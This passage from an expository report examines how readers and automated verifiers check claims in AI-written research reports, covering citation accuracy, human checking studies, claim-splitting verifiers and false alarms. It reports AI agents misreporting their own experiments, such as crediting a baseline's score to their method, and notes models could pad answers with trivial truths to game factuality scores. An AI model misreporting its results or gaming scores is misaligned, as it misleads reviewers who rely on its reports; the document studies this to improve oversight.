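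|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks on a link in one of these reports will nearly always find a relevant page, and may stop checking there. The last column probably makes the models look worse than they were, because the program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* mentions another benchmark, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Newer models have replaced all of these.

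Longer searches made citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 to 150 per report, the share of GPT-5.4's claims that their sources supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of links still worked, and more than 92% of sources were still on topic, so the reports with the most searching looked the best researched even though their sources supported the smallest share of their claims.

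None of these figures measures whether the source itself is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that tests every step from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Some participants unknowingly saw random links taken from other people's questions, and these also raised trust, though less than relevant links did. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, even though hovering over the citation number counted as a check. Those who checked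 trusted the answer less, presumably because they checked when they already had doubts.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Even a reader who opens the source can go wrong by looking only for the number. *Beyond fabrication*, published in October 2026, examined papers in which AI agents reported experiments they had run themselves. Annotators tried to trace 211 reported results to the agents' own files and failed for 53. As mentioned earlier, 47 of the 53 were real values in the wrong place. For example:

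- One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992, which the baseline method had achieved.
- Another gave 0.045 as its method's error. That number was a standard deviation from a different run.
- A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, a value that appears in the files only as the number of seconds one step took.

A program accepted every number it could find somewhere in the files. It accepted all 158 traceable results, but also 50 of the 53 that were not traceable.

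The study's own checker also asks whether the number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It is *deterministic*, meaning that it follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer, and it uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it takes three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to that number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on each matching value, and keeps the best score.
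3. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, wrong numbers close to the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The score in the second step is

words in both / (√(words in either) × √(words in the paper's passage))

If the passage has nine relevant words, the label has four, and they share three, the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or 0.32. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

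The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If a file holds hundreds of similar results with similar labels, almost any number will match something plausible, so a match proves little. In tests on deliberately wrong numbers, the decoys cut false certifications from 18.9% to 1.3%. Comparing the words does more against misattribution. One paper reported 0.1000 as a method's result, and that value appears 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

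The study also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each passage with the three best-matching entries from the files, and asked whether the number was traceable.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Other numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Language model | 95% | 36% |
| Deterministic checker | 49% | 13% |

All 19 numbers that the language model wrongly accepted were real but came from the wrong place. It rejected the six numbers that appeared nowhere, so it was good at spotting values with no source and much worse at spotting misattributed ones.

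The two methods work well together because they make different mistakes. On the 129 numbers not used for tuning, the checker certified 57, six of them wrongly. The language model rejected five of those six and none of the others, so both methods accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable. But requiring both approvals excluded 43 other traceable numbers. Across the full set of 211, 80 of the 126 numbers the checker left uncertified were traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further rather than a sign of fabrication. A certificate shows only that a recorded result supports the number, and the experiment behind that result may still be flawed.

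Claude Opus 5.5's results look like a failed spot-check. The benchmark's official judge, itself a language model, applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper. It rated Opus's papers about as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the deterministic checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. *Beyond fabrication* offers the hypothesis that the judge looked at headline numbers, which Opus reported correctly, while many of the others were hard to trace. Nobody has labelled enough of Opus's numbers to confirm this.

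### Passages or explanations?

Most reports cite prose rather than labelled data, so someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim. Software can shorten this work by retrieving the relevant passages or explaining why an answer is right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared excerpts and AI explanations with the full text. Each of their 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group of 54 could open the full article as a PDF, a second group of 54 saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third group of 54 saw an AI explanation.

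| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% |

In the study by Irons and colleagues, the explanation group was 1.18 standard deviations worse at catching wrong answers than the full-article group and 1.78 worse than the passage group. Both are very large effects. The last column of the table gives approximate catch rates, calculated from the group averages. If exactly 30% of answers were wrong and c is the catch rate, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2c − 1).

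At these catch rates, someone who checked all 40 claims in the example report would miss both fabrications 7% of the time with full sources, 4% of the time with passages, and more than a third of the time with explanations.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who saw explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a checking tool, especially when errors are rare. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have missed more than twice as many false answers as the full-article group but still scored higher overall, 95% to 90%.

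The experiment was a harsh test of explanations because the team told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Passages may also have a weakness on answers that listed or summarised several points. Accuracy on these was highest with the full article, though its lead over passages could be due to chance.

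In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind ran a broader comparison, using an AI verifier meant to give correct verdicts. Ten groups of raters judged sentences written by Gemini, and the main results cover 280 sentences on which the verifier had low confidence. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the verifier's verdict was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Adding the verifier's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than with no help. Showing two opposing AI arguments, much like a one-turn debate, neither helped nor hurt.

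After practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. Quotations then no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the fullest version of the assistance, with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages, also found that people relied too much on wrong explanations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did not find this. Its 208 participants each saw AI verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and participants chose whether to use each one or do more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when the AI explained its verdict and 32% when it explained its uncertainty, but these differences were not significant.

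In Warren and colleagues' study, the sources were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. But explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the evidence from 83% to between 55% and 57%.

Explanations probably do the most harm when people read them instead of the source. But people can be misled even when they have the source too. DeepMind's raters had quotations as well as reasoning and still followed wrong verdicts. Warren's participants may have stayed alert because half the verdicts were wrong. They would have much less reason to open the documents if the AI explainer were right 95% of the time.

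### Searching for a false claim

Searching online, the usual advice for checking doubtful claims, can make false ones more believable. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between 2019 and 2021. Participants judged the central claims of popular news articles, usually within three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. Encouraging or requiring people to search raised the share who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

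In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched the other way. The effect was about as large when other people judged the same articles months later.

The last experiment recorded what Google returned. The increase in belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them might explain the result. The search terms seemed to matter a great deal. Of searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered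 famine", 63% of searches that included both words returned unreliable sites, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, most clearly those from little-known or less reputable outlets. The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, and when the team kept only the articles with clearer verdicts, some effects were no longer statistically significant. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result for videos, with 104 people finding the misinformation less credible after searching. Search probably helps when good refutations are easy to find, and fails when searching for a false claim's distinctive terms leads to pages that repeat it.

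A search could also mislead readers of a mixed text by confirming the true parts of a sentence. Someone who searches for the claim that the trial found fewer strokes will find the real trial, evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure, and articles explaining that high blood pressure causes strokes. These results are all accurate and seem to agree with the claim. This is an inference from the research on search and belief, because Aslett and colleagues asked about each article's central claim and did not test texts that mix accurate claims with a few fabrications.

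Such a search could mislead a reader who underestimates how often false claims seem to be confirmed. Suppose 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones bring up pages that seem to agree. If a reader starts out 50% confident in a claim, finding such pages should raise that confidence only to 54%. A reader who assumes that just 20% of false claims would bring up such pages will instead become 83% confident. A search for the list of outcomes the trial measured would be a much better test, because its result depends on the part of the sentence in doubt.

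### Asking an AI for a verdict

An early experiment on AI fact-checks gave discouraging results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

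DeVerna and colleagues measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who had to view the AI fact-checks, though not by a statistically significant amount, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The harm from AI fact-checks was clearer for two kinds of headline. Belief fell by 12.8 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and rose by 9.1 points for false headlines it gave no clear verdict on, though the second figure is based on only two headlines.

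Better models have changed the average result. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans discussed recent headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot version and headline type. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The table gives the average changes in trust in the two experiments.

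| Headline | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people accepted its verdict about as readily as a correct one. They were harder to persuade that a false headline was true, but their trust in the headline still rose. The chatbots had instructions to cite at least three sources and to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, but professional fact-checks rarely exist for obscure claims in research reports.

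## Does checking every claim by machine solve the problem?

A program can check all 40 claims in the report, so no fabrication escapes just because nobody picked it. If the program's mistakes are independent, its chance of missing both fabrications depends only on its catch rate. A program that catches 80% of false claims misses both 4% of the time, and one that catches 40% misses both 36% of the time. Recent tests of automated verifiers have found catch rates near both 80% and 40%, and the verifiers also rejected some true claims.

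### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the report on the blood-pressure drug contains this sentence: "In an impressive trial of 212 patients over 65, it lowered blood pressure by an average of 8 points and prevented strokes." A typical verifier processes it in five steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims: the trial had 212 patients, they were over 65, the drug lowered their blood pressure by an average of 8 points, and it prevented strokes. The model drops "impressive", which nobody can check.
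2. The model restores the context that each claim has lost. "It prevented strokes" becomes "The drug prevented strokes in the trial of 212 patients over 65".
3. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. A model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.
5. The program combines the labels.

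Here the evidence supports three of the four claims in the sentence, so its average score is 75%. That score helps a developer compare models, but a reader needs a stricter rule that fails the whole sentence if any claim is unsupported.

*CREDENCE* (2026) explains why judging the parts of a sentence separately can help. A verifier that judges the whole sentence may overlook a part that the evidence contradicts if the evidence strongly supports two other parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this error in its own system, which sometimes left a complex statement unsplit and accepted it on partial evidence.

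### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues paid people about $4 to check each AI-written biography, so they also built an automated version of FActScore. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. One version estimated ChatGPT's accuracy at 58.7%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers.

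Individual verdicts were less reliable than the average, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Using ChatGPT as the judge gave better verdicts on single facts but sometimes a worse average, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so fewer of them cancelled out.

Later methods tried to handle more than biographies. SAFE (2024) checks claims against Google results, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes, and rewrites vague references such as "he". But it tries to check everything, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lists "3.2 is a number" among the claims it extracted. That paper's own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences for context. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, now running on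 GPT-5.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which also checks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't make clear which is meant, Claimify sets the sentence aside.

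In a comparison of methods for extracting claims, Claimify's claims covered 88% of the checkable content and VeriScore's covered 56%. A program that "checks every claim" may therefore never check a large part of the text, and it can't catch a fabrication that it didn't extract.

### A comparison on research reports

Huang and colleagues, whose PhD students caught 53% to 73% of planted errors, also tested automated verifiers on deep research reports. Their test set, part of the DeepFact-Bench benchmark, has 621 claims from 15 reports. About four in ten are unsupported, including 120 that the team altered.

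The team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, works more like a person doing research. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then checks each document for details the summary left out, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence. It judges whole sentences because the team wanted to avoid mistakes from splitting them badly into separate claims.

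Every verifier in the table except the last runs on GPT-4.1. The accuracy and cost figures come from Huang and colleagues, and the catch rates are estimates based on the precision and recall they report.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 61% | 49% | Negligible |
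| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not reported |

The first four are older pipelines, and all scored worse than a program that accepted every claim, which would have been right about 60% of the time. Their catch rates look respectable only because they rejected so many claims. On the 40-claim report, SAFE would flag about 24 claims, of which at most two could be fabrications. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team turned into a verifier, has the opposite problem and accepts nearly every claim.

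DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 would flag about five of the 40 claims, and one or two of these would be fabrications. A reader with a catch rate of 0.6 who checked every flagged claim would have a 73% chance of catching at least one fabrication, compared with 15% if they checked five claims at random.

The full version on GPT-4.1 reads about 517,000 tokens per claim, so checking 40 claims costs about $46. Verifying related claims ten at a time cuts the cost to about $8. The catch rate also falls from about 76% to 56%, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. The chance of missing both fabrications would rise from 6% to 19%, and the saving isn't worth that added risk if the report is about a drug.

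The comparison probably favors DeepFact-Eval, because experts weighed arguments from two of its versions, but none from the older pipelines, when settling the benchmark's labels. Still, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels on SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. The team re-examined the disagreements and found that many came from errors in those datasets' labels.

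DeepFact-Eval also did better with a stronger model, scoring 72.5% with the open model Qwen3-32B and 87.2% with GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better still.

### Why search snippets are not enough

VeriScore checks a claim against the titles and short extracts in search results. This works for a claim about where someone was born, but it works badly for the stroke claim because no extract is likely to mention that a trial didn't measure strokes.

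Search extracts often don't settle whether a claim is true. When Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims using up to ten search results for each, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. This policy rejects many true claims in research reports, because the evidence for them is often deep inside a paper or spread across several.

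Reading more sources doesn't help if the verifier doesn't check closely whether they support the claim. GPT-Researcher did no better when Huang and colleagues gave it a larger search budget, because it tended to accept a source on the right topic as support, and the team had deliberately kept its altered claims on topic.

Some newer checkers have stricter rules. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, instructs its verifier not to treat search snippets or its own memory as proof. If the verifier can't obtain the source, it must answer "insufficient material", so a failed download no longer counts as a factual error.

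Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reduced the computation needed for checking by using two models. A small model compares each claim with the evidence, and a larger one takes over unless the small model is more than 99% confident. The small model settled about 40% of the claims by itself. It was right on 98% of these for general claims but only 90% for scientific ones, despite its high confidence.

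### The price of checking everything by hand

Zhan and colleagues also recorded how long it takes people to check every action and claim. Two annotators went through 20 research trajectories, which include an agent's plans and intermediate notes as well as its final report. Each trajectory contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, for a total of roughly 8,800 units across the 20. One pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, at 10 to 20 seconds per unit, and the team did three rounds.

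That is a low estimate of the time needed to check facts, because the annotators were mainly checking whether a program had split up and labelled the material properly. Establishing from the literature whether a claim is true takes much longer. Huang and colleagues' experts seem to have needed 15 to 25 minutes per claim, and at that rate the 5,720 claims alone would take about 1,400 to 2,400 hours.

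The audit also shows how much adjustment an automated checker can need. The annotators found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, 46% in the second and 4% in the third. The team refined its prompts on these same trajectories, so the error rate on new ones could well be higher than 4%.

### What false alarms cost

Few evaluations measure how often a verifier is wrong when it rejects a claim. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a November 2026 study, measured this. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions on heart disease without seeing the guidelines, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against guideline passages. The study repeated this with four search configurations, three times each. People then reviewed all 606 instances in which the verifier had refuted a claim.

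| What the refuted claim really was | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Correct for a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Anyone who relied on the verifier's verdicts would have counted twice as many hallucinations as there were. The verifier also missed many, as the study estimates that about 452 of the claims it accepted were wrong. It caught 284, which implies that it caught about 39% of the wrong claims, although the uncertainty in the estimate allows anything from 23% to 75%. About 5% of the claims it ruled on were wrong, the same share as in the 40-claim report.

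The direct harm of a false alarm is the reviewer's wasted time. About half of these flags are wrong, so a reviewer would investigate about two claims for each hallucination found. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take about 43 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours if the reviewer picked claims at random, so the flags are still worth having.

As models make fewer false claims, a larger share of a checker's flags are false alarms. If only 1% of claims were false, about one in 11 flags from DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 would be correct, assuming it caught the same share of false claims and wrongly rejected the same share of true ones as before.

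A reviewer can also believe a false alarm and change a true claim into a false one. In the cardiology study, a language model made the corrections. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, the model turned 15 into errors. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers. People might resist false alarms more often than a model instructed to fix whatever the verifier refutes, but the raters in Google DeepMind's experiment also followed wrong verdicts.

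The study concludes that checking and correcting left genuine errors in only 1.7% of the final answers. This figure counts only errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end. It leaves out an estimated 452 errors that the verifier had accepted, or about one for every four answers.

Running the checks again helps catch more hallucinations. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Each run seems to have started with a new answer, so differences between the answers may explain part of the gap. The extra runs cost only a few cents per question, but they also add false alarms.

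### Splitting can change what a claim means

Checking every claim by machine can fail when a claim loses its context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith defended regulation of that industry. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier may find Smith opposing regulation of AI and wrongly reject it.

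The opposite mistake is also possible. In another of their examples, a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A splitter reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search then confirms this with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict is correct only by accident, because the page is about a different person and doesn't support the original sentence.

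One test of how missing context affects verdicts compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included all the missing context. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and a slightly higher share of the other methods' claims. Some of the disagreement may be search noise, because a longer claim brings up different pages.

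Splitters seem to introduce few outright errors. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on a verifier for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Most were minor, and none involved an invented or omitted claim.

The evidence on whether splitting improves verdicts is mixed:

- *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4, at two to four times the cost.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds a clear gain on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, and almost none when every part came with the same evidence. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence made the verdicts worse.
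- In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made verdicts on numerical claims worse, because some of the resulting questions led the model towards side issues.

Splitting therefore seems worthwhile if the verifier searches separately for each part. A stronger model that reads the whole sentence carefully may not need it, and DeepFact-Eval did well without it. Some claims are also hard to split. Song and colleagues mention the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A verifier could confirm the impeachment and each later case separately without establishing that the first influenced the others.

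### True claims that tell a false story

Suppose a trial's researchers saw their results and then chose a new main outcome, one on which the drug had done well. If a report reverses the order of these two events, it makes a dubious trial look honest. Both events did happen, so a verifier that checks each claim separately will accept them.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from this idea. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model list the events in each, and shuffled the events. The model then wrote new summaries as if the events had happened in the shuffled order. People reviewed a sample of the new summaries and found that nearly all of them changed the story's meaning but kept the individual events intact.

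The test measures how often a method scores an accurate summary above a shuffled one, so guessing would give 50%. FActScore, which splits a summary into separate claims and checks each one, reached 50.5% using GPT-4o mini. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source, because splitting had removed information the verifier needed.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, checks the order as well. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source. The score is

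(share of events × accuracy of events × order score) + (share of descriptions × accuracy of descriptions)

The order score is the fraction of event pairs that are in the right order. If a text swaps two neighbouring events out of four, one of the six pairs is wrong and the score is 0.83. DoveScore reached 65.3% overall but only 57.9% on the most lightly shuffled summaries, so it barely beat reading the whole text.

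The models in this test were all small and are now old. Current models would probably detect many more of the shuffled stories if given them whole. But no model, however good, can detect a false order from claims that don't mention order. The most natural fix is to treat "the researchers changed the outcome after seeing the results" as a separate claim. This works for order and for stated causes, but only if the splitter identifies what the text implies.

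Omissions are even harder to catch. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that correctly covers her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. Likewise, a report could describe five favourable trials accurately and leave out ten unfavourable ones. Checking every claim in the report would not reveal the omission. VeriScore penalises a text with too few supported claims, but it only counts them and does not identify which are missing.

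### Padding a score with trivial claims

A measure like FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so the report with two fabrications among 40 claims scores 95%. Adding 40 statements such as "blood pressure is a measurement" would raise the score to 97.5% without removing either fabrication. *Core* (2024) shows that several popular measures give high scores to obvious or repetitive text, and offers a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims.

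This is a serious flaw if developers train models to maximise the score, because the models may learn to pad their answers with trivial truths. It matters less to someone who uses the verifier to find errors, because the padding doesn't remove anything from the list of rejected claims. But checking the trivial truths costs money, and an error-prone verifier may reject a few of them.

### When the verifier and the author make the same mistakes

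A second verifier is most useful if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent verifiers that each miss 20% of fabrications would both miss only 4%. If they always miss the same fabrications, 20% still go undetected.

Language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models from the same developer, so a more accurate verifier may also be more similar to the model it checks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, though some of these may have counted as errors only because of the human graders' unwritten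 habits.

The cardiology study gives mixed evidence. When GPT-5.4 re-judged the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted, it refuted 113 of them too, so a second check would have corrected only about half of these false alarms. But when GPT-5.4 was given the guideline passages, it refuted 82% of the confirmed hallucinations in answers it had written itself. It also refuted three of the five errors that an expert found in a sample of accepted claims.

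*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI judge missed an error until it had the three source passages. Giving the judge good evidence therefore seems to matter at least as much as using a different model. The rule-based number checker described earlier doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, but it only works for numbers in a known set of files.

Checking a claim against a source won't catch a mistake that the source also contains. If a wrong press release misled the author, a verifier that searches the same web may find that press release too and accept the claim.

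## How can a few human checks be made to count?

Automated verifiers miss some fabrications and reject some accurate claims, so a person still has to make the final decision on at least a few claims. Five random checks with a catch rate of 0.6 find at least one of the two fabrications in the 40-claim report only about 15% of the time. The same number of checks can find more if software flags which claims to check. Other designs are meant to keep checkers alert or discourage authors from fabricating.

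### Ranking claims by risk

After watching how people read doubtful AI text, Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a tool that ranks passages by how likely they are to be wrong. It uses signals recorded while the model was writing, such as the model's highest uncertainty about any word in a passage, and doesn't look for evidence. A formula fitted to about 7,000 labelled words, sentences and longer passages turns these signals into a risk score. Readers see the riskiest passages first, with a note on what might be wrong, for instance that the text may have confused two locations.

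Eighteen regular users of language models each checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to imagine passing the text to a teammate, and they had exactly five checks for each text. Because both displays used the same formula, the experiment compared two ways of presenting risk. It had no group without guidance.

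Participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error with the labels, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. But U-Lens did not clearly make them better at recognising errors. They correctly judged only 72.5% of the passages they checked with U-Lens, compared with 62.5% with the labels, and with so few participants that difference could easily be chance.

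U-Lens still helped users catch more errors than the labels did. On these averages, users made 3.6 correct judgements per text with U-Lens, nearly all about passages with errors, so they caught at least 3.5 errors. With the labels, they made 3.1 correct judgements, some about accurate passages, so they caught between 1.4 and 3.1 errors.

Qwen3-8B again wrote the texts, and Mei and colleagues left out the nearly flawless ones, so the rest had many errors. Reports with few errors would be a harder test. When the team compared wrong and right passages from new texts, the formula gave the wrong one the higher risk score 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For whole sentences the figure was 65%. If the scores for true and false claims follow bell curves that overlap enough to give 73%, each fabrication in the 40-claim report has about a 36% chance of being among the five claims with the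 highest scores, compared with 12.5% for a random sample of five. Even with this mediocre ranking, a reader with a catch rate of 0.6 who checks those five finds at least one fabrication about 39% of the time, up from 15% with random checks.

Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But some read the rest of the text less carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra effort looking for problems the tool hadn't marked. The experiment doesn't show what share of the errors in a text participants found, so we can't tell how many they missed by reading unmarked text less carefully. The risk of missing an error is greatest for fabrications that the model wrote with confidence, since these get low scores.

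A reader can limit the damage by using one of the five checks on a random unmarked claim. That check will rarely find an error in a single report, but over several hundred reports, such checks would show how many errors the ranking misses.

### Passing only the doubtful claims to people

A verifier can also settle most claims by itself and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues ran their verifier 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence. When 62% or fewer of the runs agreed, they replaced the verdict with a majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences (15%) that went to people, the verifier was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time.

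| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Verifier only | 87.7% |
| Verifier, with people judging the doubtful 15% | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for the raters | 91.3% |

People were worse than the verifier overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the sentences where it was weakest. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the team chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which it measured the gain. Each human verdict also took more than one check, because several raters voted on each sentence.

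More careful raters could not have removed most of the remaining errors, because no person saw them. The verifier made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, and these make up three-quarters of the mistakes left in the best version.

### Auditing disagreements

The PhD students who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues improved from 60.8% to 90.9% on the hidden test claims through a procedure called *audit-then-score*. Experts first record a verdict on every claim, and then the following cycle begins:

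1. An AI verifier judges the same claims and gives its reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the recorded one, it submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. An expert compares the two cases and changes the record if the challenge is stronger.
4. The verifier receives its score against the revised record, so it loses no marks for having been right when the record was wrong.

The cycle then repeats with a better verifier. The experts didn't know how good each verifier was, but the team told them that both they and the verifiers had made mistakes in their verdicts.

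| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of all expert time | Accuracy on hidden test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the original checks. By the last audit, the experts spent less than a third as much time per claim as they had at first, partly because they now knew the reports and the evidence.

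Huang and colleagues also traced what happened to each of the 143 test claims. Their percentages match the accuracy before and after the first audit, so they appear to describe that round:

- In 44.8% of cases the expert and the verifier were both right from the start.
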